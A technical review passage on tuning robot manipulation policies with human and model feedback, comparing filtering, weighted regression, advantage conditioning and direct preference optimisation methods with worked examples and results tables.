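PACT succeeded more often on every task after less training. The operator also controlled the arm for 32% of steps instead of 47%. On the block task after 30 minutes, removing the critic correction lowered success from 90% to 60%, while removing the direct guidance lowered it to 80%.

PACT's correction may go too far. In the bad stretches, its critic underestimated the reward that followed by 0.04 to 0.15, while HIL-SERL's overestimated it by 0.02 to 0.11. But those attempts succeeded only because a person stepped in, so an estimate below the actual reward may be closer to what the policy would have earned alone.

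HIL-SERL did much worse in both of these papers than in its own, where it never failed. The tasks and robots were different, and the operators may have been less practised. Some policies might also have improved with more training time, since even the Berkeley group needed six hours for its hardest task. Nobody has compared OHP-RL and PACT on the same tasks, so these results can't show which is better.

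### Adding a learned correction to a written reward

In simulation, the task reward can be more detailed than a success label because a program has access to the exact positions of the objects. Ni, Lu and Cai (2026), in *CoRe*, use a reward written as code for the parts of a task that are easy to specify, and add a reward learned from comparisons for the rest:

r = r_code + r_learned.

Each part stays between −0.5 and 0.5, so neither can overwhelm the other. The comparisons come from a vision-language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, not from people.

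A language model writes several versions of the reward code, and the program keeps the one that agrees best with the comparisons. This is faster than training a policy on each version, and it avoids a kind of reward hacking. In a hammering task, choosing the code by task completion favoured versions that gave most of the reward for moving the nail, so the policy could learn to hit the nail with the hammer's handle. Choosing by comparisons can favour code that also rewards holding the hammer properly.

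The learned part is a network that scores images. The vision-language model compares two videos and also estimates how important each frame is. Training encourages the network to spread its rewards similarly across the frames, which helps with credit assignment.

Ni and colleagues tested each part separately on seven simulated arm tasks, with 500 comparisons per task. These are the average success rates:

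| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| First version of the code | 53% |
| Code after four rounds of revision | 83% |
| Learned reward only | 59% |
| Revised code plus learned reward | 99% |
| Benchmark's own detailed reward | 99% |

The revised code and the learned reward complement each other. On the button-pressing task, the code alone succeeded 59% of the time and the learned reward alone 9%, but together they reached 100%. The labels didn't have to be very accurate. Across all ten tasks, including three with cloth, rope and water, the vision-language model chose the video with more progress 51.5% of the time, chose the wrong one 15% of the time and otherwise gave no preference.

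The policies also worked fairly well on a real UR5 arm without further training. They opened a drawer in 90% of 20 trials, turned a dial in 70% and hammered a nail in 80%. The real set-up located the objects in these tasks with markers, which many homes and workplaces wouldn't have.

CoRe has not yet been shown to learn what people like about a movement. The researchers measured success at the task and made the simulated arm transparent in the images used to train the reward. The reward can therefore penalise hitting a nail with the wrong end of a hammer, but not an awkward movement of the arm. A natural next test would be to use human raters and show them the arm.

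## Training a policy on rollouts chosen or weighted by the reward

The trial-and-error methods described so far mostly suit small policies and simulators. Groups that tune large VLAs on real robots often use a simpler method. They record the robot's attempts, score them, and train the policy to imitate them, using the scores to set how much it learns from each one.

### Why imitation instead of trial and error

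A standard reinforcement learning update makes an action more likely if it led to a good result, which requires calculating how likely the policy was to choose that action. Physical Intelligence points out that this is difficult for vision-language-action models (VLAs) that use flow matching, because flow matching gives no simple probability for the chosen action.

*Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes two more problems. A VLA outputs many actions at once, so a critic has to estimate the value of the whole sequence. Sixteen actions of seven numbers each make 112 numbers, and a critic can easily overrate combinations on which it has little data. Reinforcement learning also usually scores only the finished action, whereas imitation gives the network a target at every denoising step.

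Torne and colleagues consider PPO, a widely used on-policy algorithm, too inefficient for real robots. Imitation can also save robot time by reusing old rollouts, demonstrations and corrections, and it uses the same loss that originally trained the policy.

### Four rollouts, three ways to use them

Suppose a robot tries four times to put a plate on a table, and a reward model scores each rollout from 0 to 1. The table below shows what a policy would learn from each rollout under three methods, assuming all four are the same length.

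| Rollout | Score | Share of training, filtered | Share of training, weighted | Label for picking up | Label for lowering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers the plate gently | 0.9 | 50% | 70% | Good | Good |
| Sets it down a little hard | 0.7 | 50% | 26% | Good | Good |
| Picks it up, then drops it | 0.2 | 0% | 2% | Good | Bad |
| Never gets a grip | 0.2 | 0% | 2% | Bad | – |

*Filtering* trains the policy to imitate only the rollouts that score above a threshold, here 0.5. A rollout that scores 0.9 gets the same weight as one that scores 0.7.

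*Weighted regression* multiplies each rollout's imitation loss by a weight proportional to e^(score/β). With β = 0.2, the gentle rollout counts nearly three times as much as the slightly hard one. A smaller β concentrates training on the best rollout, and a very large β gives plain imitation. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *VLAW* that weighted regression roughly reduces to filtering by success when failures receive a very large penalty.

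*Advantage conditioning* labels actions instead of rollouts. It needs a value function, which here predicts the final score. At the start, the prediction is 0.5, the average of all four scores. Once the robot has a grip, the prediction rises to 0.6, the average of the three rollouts that got that far. Picking up the plate is labeled "good" because it raises the prediction by 0.1, even in the rollout that ended in a drop. The drop is labeled "bad" because it lowers the prediction from 0.6 to 0.2. The policy trains on all four rollouts with these labels as an extra input, and at run time that input is always "good".

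Weighted regression can also use advantages. Gentle lowering has an advantage of 0.3 and the drop has −0.4, so with β = 0.2 the gentle lowering would count 33 times as much as the drop. But the policy would still learn almost nothing from the drop, whereas a conditioned policy learns which behavior is "bad", as does a policy conditioned on several scores.

### Keeping only the good rollouts

Lu and colleagues' method, Hi-ORS (October 2025), filters rollouts while the robot practises. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and the program discards the failures. An operator can take over at any time, but the program keeps a corrected attempt only if it succeeds. The policy trains in the background on the successes collected so far.

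The researchers used Hi-ORS to tune π0 on three tasks with two types of robot: raising an arm to a target pose, packing laundry detergent into a box, and fitting a thin moisturiser container into its base. Its average success rate was 23.3 percentage points higher than that of plain imitation. HIL-SERL, the trial-and-error system from Berkeley, matched Hi-ORS at raising the arm, though with setbacks during training, but struggled on the harder tasks when it had to train a VLA.

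On the moisturiser task, Hi-ORS reached 80% success after 1.5 hours of training. Without the operator's corrections it reached 0%, since a policy that rarely succeeds produces almost no successful rollouts to imitate. Success fell to 20% when moments in which the arm stood still were left in the data, presumably because the policy copied the pauses. When a learned classifier judged success instead of a person, the policy reached 60%. The researchers attribute this drop to the classifier wrongly reporting success while the robot was recovering from mistakes, although a difference of two trials out of ten could be chance.

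The corrections taught the policy to recover, for example by lifting the container and trying again. Allowing more tries per test raised its success rate but hardly helped the plain imitation policy. However, the program seems to keep the entire rescued attempt, including the mistake that made the operator step in, so the policy may learn to make the mistake as well as to fix it.

VLAW (February 2026) uses a reward model to filter rollouts generated by a learned simulator. Guo and colleagues started with π0.5 on a Franka arm and five types of task: stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping a whiteboard, scooping snacks and drawing a circle. In each of two rounds, the robot made 50 real attempts per type, and people recorded whether each succeeded. The researchers used the recordings to improve the simulator, which then produced 500 simulated attempts per type. A reward model picked out the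 successes, and the policy was trained on these and the real successes.

The simulator needed real failures in its training data. When the researchers tuned it only on expert demonstrations, it predicted success for 11 of 20 interactions that had failed. After they added the robot's own rollouts, it made this mistake once.

The reward model, a version of Qwen3-VL, was trained on the real success labels. When it gave yes-or-no answers on 40 hand-labelled attempts, it accepted 15 of 22 successes but also 8 of 18 failures, so more than a third of the attempts it accepted were failures. Guo and colleagues instead accepted a rollout only if the model's probability for "yes" was above 0.8. This discards some good rollouts but greatly reduces the number of bad ones.

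| Method | Success after round 1 | Success after round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering real rollouts only | 64.8% | 75.2% |
| VLAW, real and imagined rollouts | 74.4% | 86.8% |

The starting policy succeeded 46.0% of the time. Filtering the real rollouts therefore produced most of the improvement, and the imagined rollouts added 11.6 points. With 250 trials per method, that difference is too large to be chance variation between trials, though repeating the training might give a different gap. All of these labels measured success, so neither VLAW nor Hi-ORS shows whether filtering can teach a robot to do a task well rather than just complete it.

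### Peeling with a knife

Peeling is a better test of human judgement, because a robot can remove a strip of potato skin that is too thick, too short or ragged. In *How to Peel with a Knife*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) fixed a kitchen knife to a Kinova arm with two cameras and a force sensor near the blade. An operator steered the arm with a 3D mouse to record 50 strokes on cucumbers, 150 on apples and 200 on potatoes. Each potato provided about six strokes, so the data for the potato policy came from about 33 potatoes.

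The researchers first trained a diffusion policy on these demonstrations. It needed both vision and force. On potatoes, removing the force data lowered success from 80% to 60%, and using colour images instead of greyscale lowered it to 0%. Each figure comes from only five trials, but Lin and colleagues plausibly suggest that greyscale works better because it makes the policy rely on shape instead of the look of the skin.

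One expert labelled the demonstrations. The expert rated the thickness of the peel twice per second of each recording, using six categories such as "nominal" (ideal), "slightly above nominal" and "excessive". The expert also scored each whole stroke from 0 to 9, where 9 meant a long, thin peel and 3 or below meant a failure. The stroke score covers smoothness, continuity and defects, which are hard to judge from half a second of video.

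A lookup table converts both labels to numbers between 0 and 1, and the reward for each step is

r = α · thickness + (1 − α) · overall,

with α = 0.85 for apples and 0.75 for potatoes. If the thickness value is below 0.1, the reward is that value alone. For example, a long but thick apple peel gets 0.8 overall. A stretch of it with ideal thickness earns 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.97, one marked "above nominal" earns 0.38, and one marked "excessive" earns 0.

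The reward model is a small network that learns to predict r from the action and the policy's encoding of the images and forces. It is fitted directly to the scores with squared error, without pairwise comparisons or a Bradley-Terry model. On held-out strokes, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the expert's labels and ordered over 90% of pairs correctly.

**Tuning.** The original policy stays fixed, and a second network learns a small correction to each of its actions. If a is the demonstrated action, a_base the original policy's action and a_res the correction, training minimises the average of

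w · |a_res − (a − a_base)|² + λ · |a_res|².

The weight w grows exponentially with the predicted reward, as in weighted regression. The correction therefore brings the knife's motion closer to the operator's in the stretches of peeling with the highest predicted reward, while the λ term keeps the correction small.

The table compares this method with some of the alternatives, using five trials for each type of produce. Scores are on the expert's 0–9 scale.

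| Tuning | Apple success | Apple score | Potato success | Potato score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 3.8 | 80% | 5.9 |
| Weighted, both labels | 100% | 7.1 | 100% | 7.3 |
| Weighted, thickness only | 40% | 3.8 | 60% | 4.0 |
| Weighted, overall score only | 0% | 1.4 | 60% | 4.4 |
| Highest-scoring steps only | 0% | 1.0 | 80% | 5.2 |
| Both labels, original policy retrained | 0% | 1.2 | 40% | 3.0 |

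The higher success rate comes from two more apples and one more potato, which could be chance. The improvement in scores is more convincing, especially for apples. However, the untuned apple policy's results are identical to those the paper gives for a policy trained on 100 strokes, while the final policy was trained on 150. If the untuned policy had only 100, some of the gain may come from the extra data.

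Most of the alternatives left the policy worse than it was before tuning. Lin and colleagues explain that apples are slippery and curved and leave little room for error in thickness, so a slightly worse policy fails at once. Filtering may have done badly because, with only 150 strokes, discarding the mediocre steps removes much of the information about how to keep the blade in contact with the fruit.

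The results also vary in ways that are hard to explain. Two versions of the reward gave every step of a stroke the same score. One led to success rates of 0% on apples and 60% on potatoes, and the other to 40% on apples and 0% on potatoes. Five trials each are too few to establish which details of the method matter.

The policies worked on some produce outside their training data. The apple policy peeled pears in nine of ten trials, the potato policy peeled daikon radishes in eight of ten, and the cucumber policy peeled courgettes in five of ten. But the cucumber policy failed on apples, and the apple policy failed on potatoes.

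This is still one of the clearest cases in which human judgements of movement quality improved a real robot. Its main weakness is that all the labels came from one person, so it doesn't show whether other cooks would agree. Tuning also used only the operator's demonstrations, which already averaged 8.5 in a test with cucumbers, and none of the robot's own attempts. It made the robot more consistent at producing the good strokes it had seen.

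### Telling the policy which actions were better than expected

π*0.6 (November 2025) does learn from practice. People contribute to it in three ways: they demonstrate the task, judge each attempt and take over when the robot is about to fail. The judges consider several qualities, such as how neatly the robot folded a shirt and where it put it, but the program combines their answers into one success label.

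The reward is −1 for each step except the last, which gets 0 after a success and a large penalty after a failure. The value of a situation is therefore roughly minus the number of steps still needed, and much lower if failure is likely. A 670-million-parameter network learns from the outcomes of recorded attempts to predict this value from camera images and the instruction.

To judge an action, the program looks 50 steps ahead, which is one second of movement:

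advantage = (reward over the next 50 steps) + (value after 50 steps) − (value now).

Suppose the network predicts 400 more steps now and 320 one second (50 steps) later. The advantage is −50 − 320 + 400 = 30, because the robot made 80 steps' worth of progress in 50. If a shirt slips and the later prediction is 420, the advantage is −70. The real system rescales the values for each task. The value function can also help find the cause of a delayed failure. In Physical Intelligence's example, a robot grips an espresso machine's filter holder at the wrong angle and only later struggles to insert it. A good value function should fall when the robot makes the bad grip.

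During training, the VLA receives the words "Advantage: positive" for actions whose advantage is above a threshold and "Advantage: negative" for the rest. Usually, about 40% of the robot's own actions are above the threshold. For folding T-shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations were reliable but slow, only 10% were. All the operators' corrections count as positive.

Training omits the label 30% of the time, so the network also learns how actions are distributed overall. An engineer can use this to exaggerate the difference between good and ordinary actions:

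π_new(a) ∝ π(a) · [π(a | positive) / π(a)]^β.

If a movement makes up 20% of all actions but 40% of the positive ones, the policy chooses it 40% of the time with β = 1 and 64% of the time with β = 2. Large values of β can make the robot move too aggressively, so the company mostly relied on the threshold instead.

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a policy given the label "positive" would behave the same as one trained only on the positive actions. The argument for also training on the other actions is that large networks generalise better with more data, and that a failed fold still contains useful information about cloth. The company didn't test this directly, because it didn't train a policy on the positive actions alone for comparison.

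The π*0.6 paper compared advantage conditioning with weighted regression and a version of PPO, using the same recordings of folding T-shirts and shorts. The policy trained with advantage conditioning folded far more items per hour than either alternative. Weighted regression succeeded fairly often but was slow. Part of the gap may come from pretraining, since π*0.6 had already used advantage labels at that stage, while both alternatives started from an ordinary pretrained VLA.

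Compared with tuning on demonstrations, practice more than doubled successes per hour on making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved failures. For espresso, this took 414 attempts without help and 429 with corrections. The success rate exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry. On folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections raised successes per hour by 50%. In a July 2026 version of the paper, Physical Intelligence adds that training only on demonstrations and corrections, without the robot's own attempts, gave worse results on this task.

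Another experiment targeted one fault. An attempt succeeded only if the robot folded a T-shirt with its collar centred and facing up, and each attempt began from a position in which the robot had often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time. According to the main text, the improvement came from the robot's own attempts alone, but an appendix to the November version also lists 658 attempts with corrections for this experiment. Whichever account is right, a human standard stated as a yes-or-no rule had a large effect.

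Speed is the only quality that π*0.6 scores on a scale, so its training does not favor the neater of two acceptable folds. Torne and colleagues also object that a signal based only on the outcome is too sparse for long tasks, where successes may be rare.

### Missing behaviour and wrong scores

None of these methods can reliably teach a movement that is absent from the recordings. Weighting multiplies the old policy's probability of each action, so an action with zero probability stays at zero. A neural network may generalise a little beyond its data, as in Torne and colleagues' peg task, but the training gives it no guidance on which new movements to try. Physical Intelligence relies on the policy's randomness and on operators' corrections for new behaviour. VLAW's simulator allows many more attempts from the same starting point, but the same policy chooses the actions.

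Rare behaviour also becomes more common only slowly if the score ignores it. Suppose 5% of rollouts set the plate down gently, 55% drop it into the right place and 40% fail. Filtering by success raises the share of gentle placements only to 8%, and the share of drops to 92%. A reward model trained on people's judgements of gentleness would favour gentle placements over drops, provided its scores were right.

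If the scores are wrong, the policy learns the wrong behaviour. Weighting rollouts by their scores is meant to produce the same mix of behaviour as the penalty formula in the earlier drawer example, so it would also make the policy open the wrong drawer more often. Labelling every operator correction as positive carries a similar risk, because operators can be clumsy. When outcomes vary by chance, filtering can also favour risky behaviour that happened to succeed, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

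The policy imitates false successes, so they again do more harm than missed ones. A strict threshold therefore makes sense as long as enough rollouts pass it. People can also catch errors by watching the accepted rollouts before the policy trains on them. Watching 50 rollouts of 20 seconds each takes about 17 minutes, but watching 500 imagined ones would take nearly three hours.

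## Tuning a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model

Filtering and weighting both need a score for each rollout, so a group that starts from people's comparisons has to fit a reward model first. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for language models, where two answers to the same question make a natural pair. Robots seldom produce pairs that match so well, and the robot versions of DPO differ mainly in how they handle this.

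### Writing the reward in terms of the policy

The derivation starts from the formula in the earlier drawer example, which gives the best policy under a penalty with weight β for leaving the starting policy π₀. For a single action a in situation s, with reward r, it becomes

π(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · e^(r(s, a)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

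r(s, a) = β ln [π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)] + β ln Z(s).

The best policy therefore determines the reward, up to a constant for each situation. Computing Z(s) would mean adding up a term for every possible action, which is far too expensive. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(s) is the same for both actions, so it cancels. Call the first term u(a). If a rater preferred a⁺ to a⁻, the loss is

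−ln [1 / (1 + e^(u(a⁻) − u(a⁺)))].

This is the usual comparison loss, with the *implicit reward* u in place of a reward model's score. Dropping Z(s) does no harm because adding the same amount to every action's reward in a situation doesn't change the predicted answers or the best policy.

Suppose a robot is holding a plate above a table. Its starting policy lowers the plate 20% of the time and drops it 40% of the time, and a rater prefers lowering it to dropping it. The table below compares the starting policy with two possible results of training, using β = 0.5.

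| Policy | Lowers | Drops | Does something else | u(lower) | u(drop) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20% | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Result 1 | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0.35 | −0.35 | 0.41 |
| Result 2 | 10% | 5% | 85% | −0.35 | −1.04 | 0.41 |

Both policies have the same loss because each has raised the ratio of lowering the plate to dropping it from 1:2 to 2:1. But the second lowers the plate half as often as before and mostly takes actions that no rater has judged. This weakness matters a lot on real robots.

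In tests on language models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as fitting a reward model and running PPO. It also needs no new samples from the model during training. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes it as much simpler to implement and more stable.

### What changes with a robot

Z(s) cancels only if both actions start from the same situation. If one clip starts with the gripper already on the plate and the other with the gripper across the table, Z(s) differs between them, and the loss attributes part of the first clip's head start to its actions. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robotic Policy Learning via Human-assisted Action Preference Optimization*, point out that good and bad actions from the same situation are hard to collect because a robot can't undo what it has done. Language models don't have this problem because they can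 answer the same question twice.

A label may also cover hundreds of actions, and it constrains only the sum of their log-probabilities, so the credit assignment problem recurs inside the policy. Trajectory-wise preference optimisation (TPO), which applies DPO to whole trajectories, has this problem. *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that a whole trajectory takes so much memory that the program has to skip some of the trajectory's steps.

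The third difficulty is that DPO needs the probability of an action, which diffusion and flow-matching policies don't readily provide. The usual substitute is the network's error when it removes noise from that action. If ℓ₀ is the starting policy's average squared error and ℓ is the tuned policy's, Wu and colleagues use

u(a) = (β/2) · (ℓ₀(a) − ℓ(a)).

An action therefore counts as more likely if the tuned network reconstructs it more accurately than the starting one did.

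Some VLAs output actions as tokens, the way a language model outputs words, and these do give probabilities. But treating actions as tokens ignores the distances between them, so a token that would move the gripper a millimetre too far is as wrong as one that would move it ten centimetres too far.

### Contrastive Preference Learning

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, deal with the first difficulty by assuming that raters judge by regret. In a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards the policy for some randomness, with weight α, the advantage of an action under the best policy is exactly

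A(s, a) = α ln π(a | s).

The regret model predicts that raters prefer the clip with the larger total advantage, so a clip's score becomes

S = α Σ γᵗ ln π(aₜ | sₜ),

where γ is the discount factor. The loss is the usual one, with S in place of a reward total. Clips can start anywhere, since each advantage already compares an action with the alternatives in its own situation.

Suppose the policy gives the three actions in clip A probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and those in clip B 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The products are 0.12 and 0.03. With α = 0.5 and no discounting, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 67%. If the rater does prefer A, training makes all of A's actions more likely, including any wobble, and all of B's less likely.

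The method also removes the unknown constant that could teach a robot to stall, since action probabilities must add up to 1 and a policy can't raise all of them at once. Hejna and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy when given unlimited comparisons from raters who follow the regret model.

With limited data, many policies fit equally well, including some that mostly choose actions absent from the recordings, like Result 2 in the table. *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the rejected clip's score in the loss by a factor λ. If λ is below 1, the loss rises when both clips become less likely by the same amount, which discourages the policy from shifting toward unrecorded actions.

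On simulated Meta-World tasks with camera images, Hejna and colleagues first trained policies by imitation and then tuned them on comparisons. Their method performed as well as reinforcement learning on a learned reward, but trained 1.6 times as fast and used a quarter of the parameters. With denser comparisons, it did better on five of six tasks.

### Twenty rankings that produce two hundred

In their real-robot experiment with RAPL, Tian and colleagues tuned the policy with DPO but still used a reward model to produce the labels. They trained a diffusion policy for a Franka arm on 100 demonstrations per task, which showed several ways of doing it. The user wanted the robot to pick up a cup by its handle without touching the inside, to hold a bag of chips by its edges, and to take a fork by the handle and place it gently in a bowl. Before tuning, the policy often put a finger in the cup,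 crushed the chips, or touched the fork's tines and dropped it outside the bowl.

The user ranked 20 sets of videos per task, and the researchers trained RAPL's image encoder on those rankings. They used the resulting reward, which measures how closely a rollout matches a preferred video, to rank 200 more. They then tuned the policy on these new rankings with DPO, using pairs of action sequences that the original policy had produced from the same first image. Because both sequences in a pair share that image, Z(s) cancels, at least at the start of each attempt.

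To test a policy, the researchers arranged the objects in 15 ways. Each time, the robot sampled 100 possible movements, grouped them into four types and carried out the most likely type. The user graded the behaviour as good or bad. The table shows the share of good grades.

| Task | Original policy | 100 hand-labelled rankings | RAPL, 20 rankings | Standard reward network, 20 rankings | Standard reward network, 60 rankings |
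|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Fork | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Bag | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Over the three tasks, good attempts rose from about 12 in 45 to about 30 in 45, much more than luck would produce. The comparison with hand-labelled rankings is less certain, since a difference of 0.1 is only one or two attempts. On average, RAPL and the hand-labelled rankings did equally well, although RAPL may be worse on the fork task.

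When the labels came from a poor reward model, the standard reward network trained on 20 rankings, the resulting policies were on average no better than the original.

These scores measure how closely the robot's motion matched what people wanted, which success rates usually don't measure. But the person who gave them, like Ding and colleagues' raters, had also supplied the preferences used to train the reward.

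### Learning from the seconds before a correction

Xia and colleagues' method (June 2025) gets its preferences from an operator who takes over when the robot is about to fail. The program labels the robot's last ten actions before each takeover as undesirable, and all the other actions, including the operator's, as desirable. It then scores actions one at a time, so it doesn't need pairs from the same situation. With u(a) = ln [π(a | s) / π₀(a | s)], σ for the logistic function and z for the policy's overall distance from the starting policy, training maximises

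- λ₁ · σ(u − z) for desirable actions
- λ₂ · σ(z − u) for undesirable ones.

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ address the problem with tokens. To set them, the program decodes the policy's predicted action and measures its distance from the recorded one. A desirable action gets more weight when the prediction is far from it, and an undesirable action gets more weight when the prediction is close to it.

Tuning OpenVLA, an openly released VLA that outputs tokens, on four simulated tasks with 50 trajectories each raised its average success rate from 40.5% to 48%. The same approach without the distance weighting reached 43.5%, TPO reached 41.5%, and imitation of the corrections reached 39%. DPO lowered the rate to 37%, but its rejected actions were the policy's own predictions with random noise added. The policy therefore learned to avoid mistakes it would never have made, so the result is weak evidence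 against DPO.

On a real arm, the task was to fit a square piece onto a peg. After 20 trajectories with corrections, the method succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, compared with 15 for TPO and 13 for the original policy. The researchers also tested a moved peg, a different tablecloth and a peg of another colour. Across all four conditions, the method succeeded in 45 of 80 trials, TPO in 36 and the original policy in 25. The gain over the original policy is convincing, but the lead over TPO could be chance.

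The ten-step rule is crude. If a mistake began more than ten steps before the operator intervened, the rule still labels the actions that caused it "desirable". If the operator intervened out of caution, it labels ten good actions "undesirable".

### Rewinding to before the mistake

FlowPRO (June 2026) collects a matched pair of trajectory segments from each operator intervention. When the operator sees the robot making a mistake, they choose how far to rewind, and the arm returns to that earlier position. A headset shows the camera image from that moment so the operator can put the objects back where they were. The operator then steers the robot through the correct movement. The pair consists of the robot's failed segment and the operator's correction, which both start from the same situation.

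The two paths soon separate, though, and after that no state has both a good and a bad action. Wu and colleagues construct the missing good actions geometrically. For each state on the failed path, the program finds the nearest point on the corrected path and draws a smooth curve from the state to a point slightly further along that path. The resulting one-second movement becomes the preferred action, and the robot's actual next second of movement becomes the rejected one. A single correction therefore provides labels for many moments. For states on the corrected path, the program uses the same action as both preferred and rejected, so the comparison has no effect and the policy just learns to imitate the operator.

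To stop the policy from drifting like Result 2, the loss includes a penalty on the implicit reward of each action in the pair:

½ ln(1 + e^u) + ½ ln(1 + e^(−u)).

The penalty is smallest when u = 0 and grows as u moves away from 0 in either direction. In the plate example, it exceeds its minimum by 0.03 for Result 1 and by 0.14 for Result 2, so training now favours the policy that lowers the plate. The third term in the loss is an ordinary imitation loss on the preferred actions.

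FlowPRO was tested on four tasks with a two-armed robot. The policies were first trained on 298 to 773 demonstrations per task, and three rounds of corrections then added 90 to 161 pairs per task. These are the success rates with π0.5 as the starting VLA, each based on 100 attempts for each of three training runs.

| Method | Pack cosmetics | Cap a pen | Insert a USB plug | Pack a pencil case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
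| Imitation of corrections | 86% | 86% | 82% | 85% |
| Imitation, newest corrections weighted more | 93% | 92% | 89% | 87% |
| Advantage conditioning, as in π*0.6 | 92% | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| TPO | 95% | 93% | 91% | 90% |
| FlowPRO | 99% | 99% | 95% | 93% |

On average, FlowPRO failed less than half as often as the next best method, and it was the fastest on every task. The evidence is unusually thorough for a real robot, and the results were similar with π0 as the starting policy. About half of FlowPRO's lead over plain imitation disappears when imitation training also gives the newest corrections more weight, so not all of the gain comes from the comparisons. The test of advantage conditioning may also underestimate that method, because these policies, unlike π*0.6, were not pretrained with advantage labels.

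On the cosmetics task, the researchers removed parts of the loss and trained for one round. "New positions" means the objects started in places the original demonstrations never covered.

| Loss | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| Full FlowPRO | 94% | 91% |
| Without imitation | 88% | 81% |
| Imitation only | 90% | 75% |
| DPO and imitation, no penalty | 87% | 70% |
| DPO only | 13% | 5% |

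With DPO alone, the policy almost stopped working. The implicit reward of the operator's own actions fell to around −100, but the rejected actions always stayed lower still, so training was going well by the measure that DPO optimises. In the table, with the penalty constraining the policy, the failed attempts added little in familiar positions but 16 points in new ones. Without the penalty, adding the comparisons was worse than imitation alone.

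An operator must still decide when and how far to rewind, and must be able to restore the scene, which is easy with a USB plug but impossible if a plate has broken.

### Ranking the robot's options before it moves

*DeformPAM* (Chen, Xue and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy with DPO but does not use it to control the robot. The two-armed robot swept nuts into a T shape, arranged a rope loop into a circle and unfolded crumpled T-shirts. The policy selects where a complete action, such as a sweep or a fling, starts and ends, rather than outputting small movements, so each label covers one decision.

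At each state, the original policy proposed eight actions. An annotator marked an ideal action, ranked the better proposals and put the ones too poor to rank in a separate group. The ideal action counted as better than all the proposals, and every ranked proposal counted as better than every unranked one, so a single state produced many comparisons. The robot could carry out only one action per state, so the annotators had to predict how the others would turn out. They labeled 100 to 200 states per task.

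After tuning a copy of the policy with DPO, the researchers kept both networks. At run time, the original policy proposed eight actions, the program computed each one's implicit reward from the two networks' denoising errors, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring action. In 20 trials per task, this method left the nuts, rope and shirts closer to their target shapes than the original policy did. Coverage of the T-shirt improved with more proposals.

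Taking the proposals from the DPO-tuned policy instead gave worse results on the two shaping tasks. On the T-shirts, it did worse than the original policy without ranking. Chen and colleagues suspect that tuning on so little data made the network forget some of what it had learned from the demonstrations. The tuned copy could still distinguish good actions from bad ones, even though it had become worse at producing good ones.

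### With or without an explicit reward model

DeformPAM also compared its implicit reward with an explicit scoring network trained on the same rankings. The implicit reward led to better nut and rope shapes, while the explicit one did well on the T-shirts. Chen and colleagues think the explicit network overfitted. They note that research on language models found the reverse, perhaps because it had far more data. Tian and colleagues' standard reward network also failed with 20 rankings. With very few labels, it seems to help if the reward starts from a trained policy or a good image encoder that the robot already has.

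Luu and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly by training policies on the same 10,000 comparisons with and without a reward model. Gemini labelled the comparisons, with 69% to 81% of labels correct. Over four Meta-World tasks, Contrastive Preference Learning succeeded 70.0% of the time and reinforcement learning on a fitted reward 61.7%. With correct labels, Contrastive Preference Learning reached 78.3%. The researchers favoured their own method by tuning a setting that limits overfitting for each task, but with the same setting throughout it would still have averaged 68.7%. They also say the reward model probably needed more tuning here, so the comparison may understate how well it can perform, but the need for that tuning is also a reason to do without a reward model.

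Direct training took 0.4 hours instead of 1.3 and used a fifth of the parameters. The time saved is small next to the roughly ten hours that Gemini needed to label the comparisons. Direct training saves more time on a physical robot, because the policy can learn from a fixed set of comparisons instead of practicing by trial and error.

Direct training avoids the instability of a critic that learns from a changing reward, but FlowPRO's 13% shows that it can fail just as badly for other reasons. It also doesn't prevent causal confusion, since DPO could teach the policy to bend the elbow even without a reward model.

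An explicit reward is easier to inspect because an engineer can use it to score recorded failures before any policy trains on it, as Luo and colleagues did with the wrong drawers. An implicit reward exists only once the policy has been tuned, so Wu and colleagues' plots of u exposed the collapse only after training.

An explicit reward model is also much easier to reuse. It can score new rollouts, help choose the next pair for a rater to compare, or provide rewards while the robot practices without a person present. If it scores images, it may work on another arm, as RAPL's reward did on the simulated Kuka. An implicit reward can score new actions by the same robot, but it is tied to that robot's action format, so a new arm or hand would need new comparisons.

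For a single robot with an operator beside it, the evidence is currently stronger for correcting mistakes and training directly on the pairs. A group that expects to change robots, or wants the robot to practise alone, still has good reason to fit the reward model. It can then tune the policy with DPO, as Tian and colleagues did, provided it first checks some of the reward model's rankings against a person's.
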